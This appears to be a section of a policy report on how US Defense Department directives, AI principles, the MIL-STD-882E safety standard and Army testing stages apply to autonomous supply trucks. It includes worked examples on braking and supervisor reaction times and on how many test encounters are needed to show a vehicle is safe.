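Officials approve a truck, including its display, long before a sergeant has to rely on it. For an American supply truck, that approval depends more on an engineering standard for system safety and a series of Army tests than on the well-known rules about autonomous weapons.

### The weapons directive and the unarmed truck

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

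Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive does not require an operator to be in constant control. It adds that in 2016 American diplomats described the directive's standard for human judgment as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. A weapon that selects its own targets could meet the standard if the people who authorised and launched it had used enough judgment beforehand. Even officials sometimes describe the standard more strictly, as a requirement for a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

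The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so none of this applies to an ordinary supply truck. Such a truck could drive itself through a village with nobody watching without violating the directive, though it may break other rules.

The exclusion makes sense for a policy about the use of force, but it means the directive's requirements for weapon controls don't cover supply trucks. Those controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The same requirements could help truck supervisors like the sergeant with the unexplained red light.

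If the Army arms the truck, the directive applies, and the amount of review depends mainly on who selects the targets:

| Weapon on the truck | Pentagon category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier selects each target and fires remotely | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A turret fires at incoming drones by itself, and an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Normally no, if it is defending the vehicle |
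| A gun selects and fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

The anti-drone turret is the most likely of these on a supply route, and the driverless pickup at Fort Bragg already had one. The 2023 revision exempts such turrets from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles against objects rather than people, but the directive's other requirements still apply.

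Under the directive, a weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions or intended environment change so much that the first review no longer covers it. Retraining an armed truck's targeting software, or moving the truck from desert to forest, could therefore require a new review. The directive doesn't require one for an unarmed truck making the same move, although the change in terrain may affect the truck's driving software more than it would affect a gun.

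### The review that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the update every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so some of the new policy may be secret.

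The memorandum may matter more for supply trucks than the directive, because part of it covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. This AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. For convoys, this means watching the trucks and stopping them. A truck could meet this definition even if nobody could establish why it stopped or who told it to.

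Another clause says that no company or adversary may be able to disable such a system, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor therefore could not secretly change how a truck classifies ditches. Read literally, the clause also counts against a truck that brakes whenever it loses its "keep going" signal, since an enemy with a jammer could disable it. The drafters were probably thinking of vendors' remote access and cyberattacks, and it would be a pity if the clause discouraged engineers from using a sensible fail-safe on training areas.

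Congress may also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. NOTUS reported that the Senate's defence authorisation bill would do this and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving these weapons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *Defense Readout* (2026) that, on 17 November, House and Senate staff were still negotiating a compromise. The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

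### Traceable and governable

The five AI principles that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020 also cover unarmed systems. Under them, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

*Traceable* means that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and that its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited. For a convoy, this would require at least that supervisors know what their trucks tend to misread and that Army engineers can find out what the vendor trained the software on. Requiring a log of each trip would be a reasonable extension, but the principle mainly covers how people build and use the system, so a vendor with excellent design documents could claim to comply without keeping trip logs.

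*Governable* means that the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The truck that drifted out of the cleared strip met the second requirement because it had a working stop button, but it failed the first because its display gave the sergeant no way to detect the drift.

The principle doesn't specify who must do the detecting, but a bill published by Senator Coons's office (2026) would require the department to deploy autonomy and AI so that human operators keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and a means of disengaging the system. The wording isn't limited to weapons, so it would probably cover a supply truck. That would help supervisors, because a vendor could no longer satisfy the rule with software that monitors itself and reports nothing.

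For now, the principles have little force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report. The department had turned the principles into six "tenets" and 64 pieces of work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 were incomplete in April, and that the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts. The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

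Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, called the document containing the tenets a memo, "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These answers suggest that a truck programme that ignored the tenets would not be unusual, although ten is a small sample from 378 reported uses of AI and some of the projects were at an early stage.

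A narrower instruction with more authority took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help an investigator trace a faulty line of braking code to the tool that wrote it. The rule may not cover the pictures a vendor used to train the truck's own neural network.

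Britain has put its principles into a departmental directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which covers military AI in general. Its principle of "understanding" requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system *and its outputs*, and that designers build in a way for them to do so. This comes closer to requiring a readable display than "traceable" does, though a project team still has to decide what counts as appropriate.

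NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability" and "governability", in language close to the American text. They leave most of the implementation to member states. German and American troops in a mixed convoy would therefore use similar terms for oversight but have no common test of whether either army's trucks provide it.

### How much testing the software needs

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, gives American engineers more specific instructions. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the safety process must assess hazards from autonomy, AI and unmanned systems, so it covers unarmed autonomous trucks.

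For a mechanical part, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. They might know from experience how often a brake line bursts. Software is usually written for one application, so it has no comparable failure history. As the software-testing company LDRA explains, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

Accident severity has four levels. A *catastrophic* accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause a permanent partial disability or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The limits for *marginal* and *negligible* accidents are lower.

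Software's control over hardware has five levels. According to definitions reproduced in slides from an NDIA tutorial, "autonomous" software, the highest level, controls the hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention", whereas "semi-autonomous" software, the next level down, leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a fault and intervene.

Here, "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" don't have their everyday meanings, because the label can depend on whether something reliably catches the machine's errors. A truck that drives itself across a county could count as semi-autonomous if it has such a check, and a simple automatic brake could count as autonomous if it has none.

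Together, severity and control give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip analysing the code, and at index 3 it can also skip analysing the detailed design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work beyond establishing that the software belongs there.

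### A follower that doesn't brake

Suppose an unoccupied follower is carrying guided rockets along a track at 15 km/h. The truck ahead has stopped, and the follower should begin to brake gently when it is 50 metres away, but its software fails to detect the truck. Nobody is near either vehicle. A collision could ruin more than $1 million worth of rockets, so the severity is critical.

With full braking at 4 metres per second squared, the follower needs about 2 metres to stop. A remote supervisor therefore has about 11.5 seconds to notice the fault and get a stop command to the brakes.

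In the damaged bridge example, a supervisor needed about 9.4 seconds before braking began if the alert was spoken and gave a reason, and about 26 seconds if it was a silent icon. If the follower has a separate radar that measures the distance ahead and triggers the spoken warning "stopped truck, not braking", the supervisor can stop the follower with almost 9 metres to spare. The braking software counts as semi-autonomous, and its index is 2.

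If the radar is removed and the display relies on the same software that missed the truck, the supervisor has only a camera picture to show that something is wrong. The follower hits the truck ahead long before the supervisor works this out. The braking software has not changed, but it now counts as autonomous, with an index of 1.

A supervisor who can't audit the vehicle therefore undermines the safety rating as well as the supervision. If engineers assume that the supervisor will catch braking faults, they can choose index 2 and leave the code unexamined. If they are wrong, the truck reaches the unit with less analysis than the standard requires, and the paperwork doesn't show the gap. A sergeant keeping a general eye on four trucks also doesn't count as "predetermined" detection, because that isn't a planned way to detect a particular fault.

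High speed can remove the safeguard even with a good display. At 40 km/h, the supervisor has only 3.1 seconds, so the software counts as autonomous with or without the radar warning.

If a soldier might be standing between the trucks, the accident is catastrophic and the index is 1 in both cases. It would be 2 only if the software were "redundant fault-tolerant", which requires independent back-ups for each dangerous condition and something other than the software to complete its commands. A truck that brakes on its own computer's order probably doesn't qualify. A monitor in the cab might react faster than a remote supervisor but could also die in the collision, so RAND's cautious first step may not change the index either.

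Index 1 requires analysis of the code, which is difficult when the driving software is proprietary or relies on a neural network. The standard does not ban the vehicle if the programme leaves the index 1 work undone, but the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. It must then either pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk formally, which at least establishes, before anyone is hurt, who is responsible for the decision.

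Engineers also use fault trees, diagrams that combine the separate failures needed to cause an accident. Another set of NDIA slides quotes the armed services' software safety handbook, which tells engineers to give a software error a probability of 1 when no analysis supports a lower figure. In the example, a collision requires the software to miss the truck *and* the supervisor to miss the fault. If the software's probability of error is 1 and the supervisor misses one fault in ten, the combined probability is 0.1. It rises to 1 if the supervisor has no way to detect the fault. The convention is deliberately pessimistic, but it shows how much the safety case can depend on a single supervisor.

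### From the proving ground to the unit

The Army normally takes a new vehicle through five stages:

1. **Developmental tests.** Engineers measure braking, steering, reliability and so on, usually at a proving ground, and try to provoke failures.
2. **Safety release.** Before soldiers use the vehicle in a trial, the Army Test and Evaluation Command issues a document that lists its known hazards and the limits on its use.
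3. **Soldier trials.** Ordinary troops operate the vehicle in conditions closer to real missions.
4. **Safety confirmation.** The command reports its safety findings to the officials who will decide whether to field the vehicle.
5. **Materiel release.** The Army certifies that the vehicle is safe, suitable and supportable with parts and training. A conditional release lets units have it while the programme fixes specified problems.

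The safety release probably has the most direct effect on the supervisor. It might limit followers to 25 km/h, keep people 30 metres away from moving trucks, or require a safety driver in each cab. Such limits can make up for a weak display, but they also affect what testers can learn from the soldier trial. If every truck has a safety driver, for example, testers learn little about whether a remote supervisor would have caught the same faults.

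Expedient Leader Follower had this problem, because its trucks had a driver on board for nearly all of their miles. Those miles are useful evidence about the sensors, the steering and the wear on the trucks. To learn from them about trucks with empty cabs, an evaluator would need to know how often a driver braked because the software hadn't.

The Army doesn't appear to have published that count, or the safety releases for Expedient Leader Follower or its replacement, ATV-S. Nor does it appear to have published test results that explain why it chose Carnegie Robotics for ATV-S. Some secrecy is justified, but the overall number of takeovers per thousand miles would reveal little sensitive information.

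### Familiar routes and new ground

Suppose a truck drives 100 laps of a test course with 12 ditches and stops correctly at every ditch, making 1,200 correct stops. If these were independent trials, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the truck fails to stop correctly at fewer than about 0.25 percent of ditches.

But the truck has encountered only 12 ditches. If its software either always detects a given ditch or always misses it, the later laps add almost no evidence, and the miss rate could be as high as 22 percent at the same confidence level. At that rate, the truck could miss nearly nine ditches on a new road with 40.

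The truth is somewhere between these figures, because light, mud and plants change from lap to lap. Even so, driving past 100 different ditches once each would be better evidence about a new road than the 1,200 stops. It would support a limit of about 3 percent, as long as the 100 resembled the ditches on that road. An army that plans to use its trucks in forests should therefore spend its test budget on more places, even if that means fewer miles in each.

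The presidential memorandum seems to reflect the problem. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". No test can cover every such condition, but a programme can test whether the truck detects that it is somewhere unfamiliar and then slows down, stops or asks for help. That would probably be more useful to a supervisor than many more laps of a test track.

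### When prototypes go to soldiers first

Rapid prototyping changes the order of these stages because soldiers try early versions while engineers are still developing them, as in the Hawaii trials. These trials still require a safety release, but it has to rely on less evidence, so its limits should be tighter. Some of the trial evidence may also be out of date by the time the military buys the vehicles, if the vendor has updated the software.

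On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department expands and which it drops, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised that nobody would declare the new systems ready "on paper". The letter didn't give a start date for operational testing.

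Testing vehicles early in exercises with soldiers is valuable because soldiers find problems that engineers on a proving ground never think to test for, and because a five-year delay leaves troops without the protection a truck could provide. But exercises are much better at showing that a vehicle is useful than that it is safe. If a truck fails to brake for a person once in 2,000 encounters, the fault has about a 95 percent chance of not appearing in an exercise with 100 encounters. The truck could win the competition and then kill someone in its first year of use across a large fleet.

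Who runs the tests also matters. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside the units will understand their needs, but may find it harder to delay a vehicle that their own organisation is about to deploy.

A September memo on counter-drone systems suggests what faster approval could look like. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers should issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system.

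The memo doesn't cover supply trucks, though it could cover an anti-drone turret mounted on one. Its approach would be reasonable for driving software if the truck stays on routes like those it was tested on. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult, because a vendor might call a retrained terrain network a routine update. A programme could settle this in advance by listing the changes that always reopen the review, such as new weights in the obstacle detector, a higher speed limit, or removing the soldier from the cab.

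Speed and careful testing conflict less when the technology is mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) says in its subtitle that requiring mature technologies "could enable" a shift to rapid delivery. For supply trucks, that would favour releasing the functions one at a time. The Army could first field follower trucks with human monitors in the cabs, only on the kinds of road it has tested, and count every takeover. It could then remove the monitors once trials show that remote supervisors catch the faults the monitors caught.
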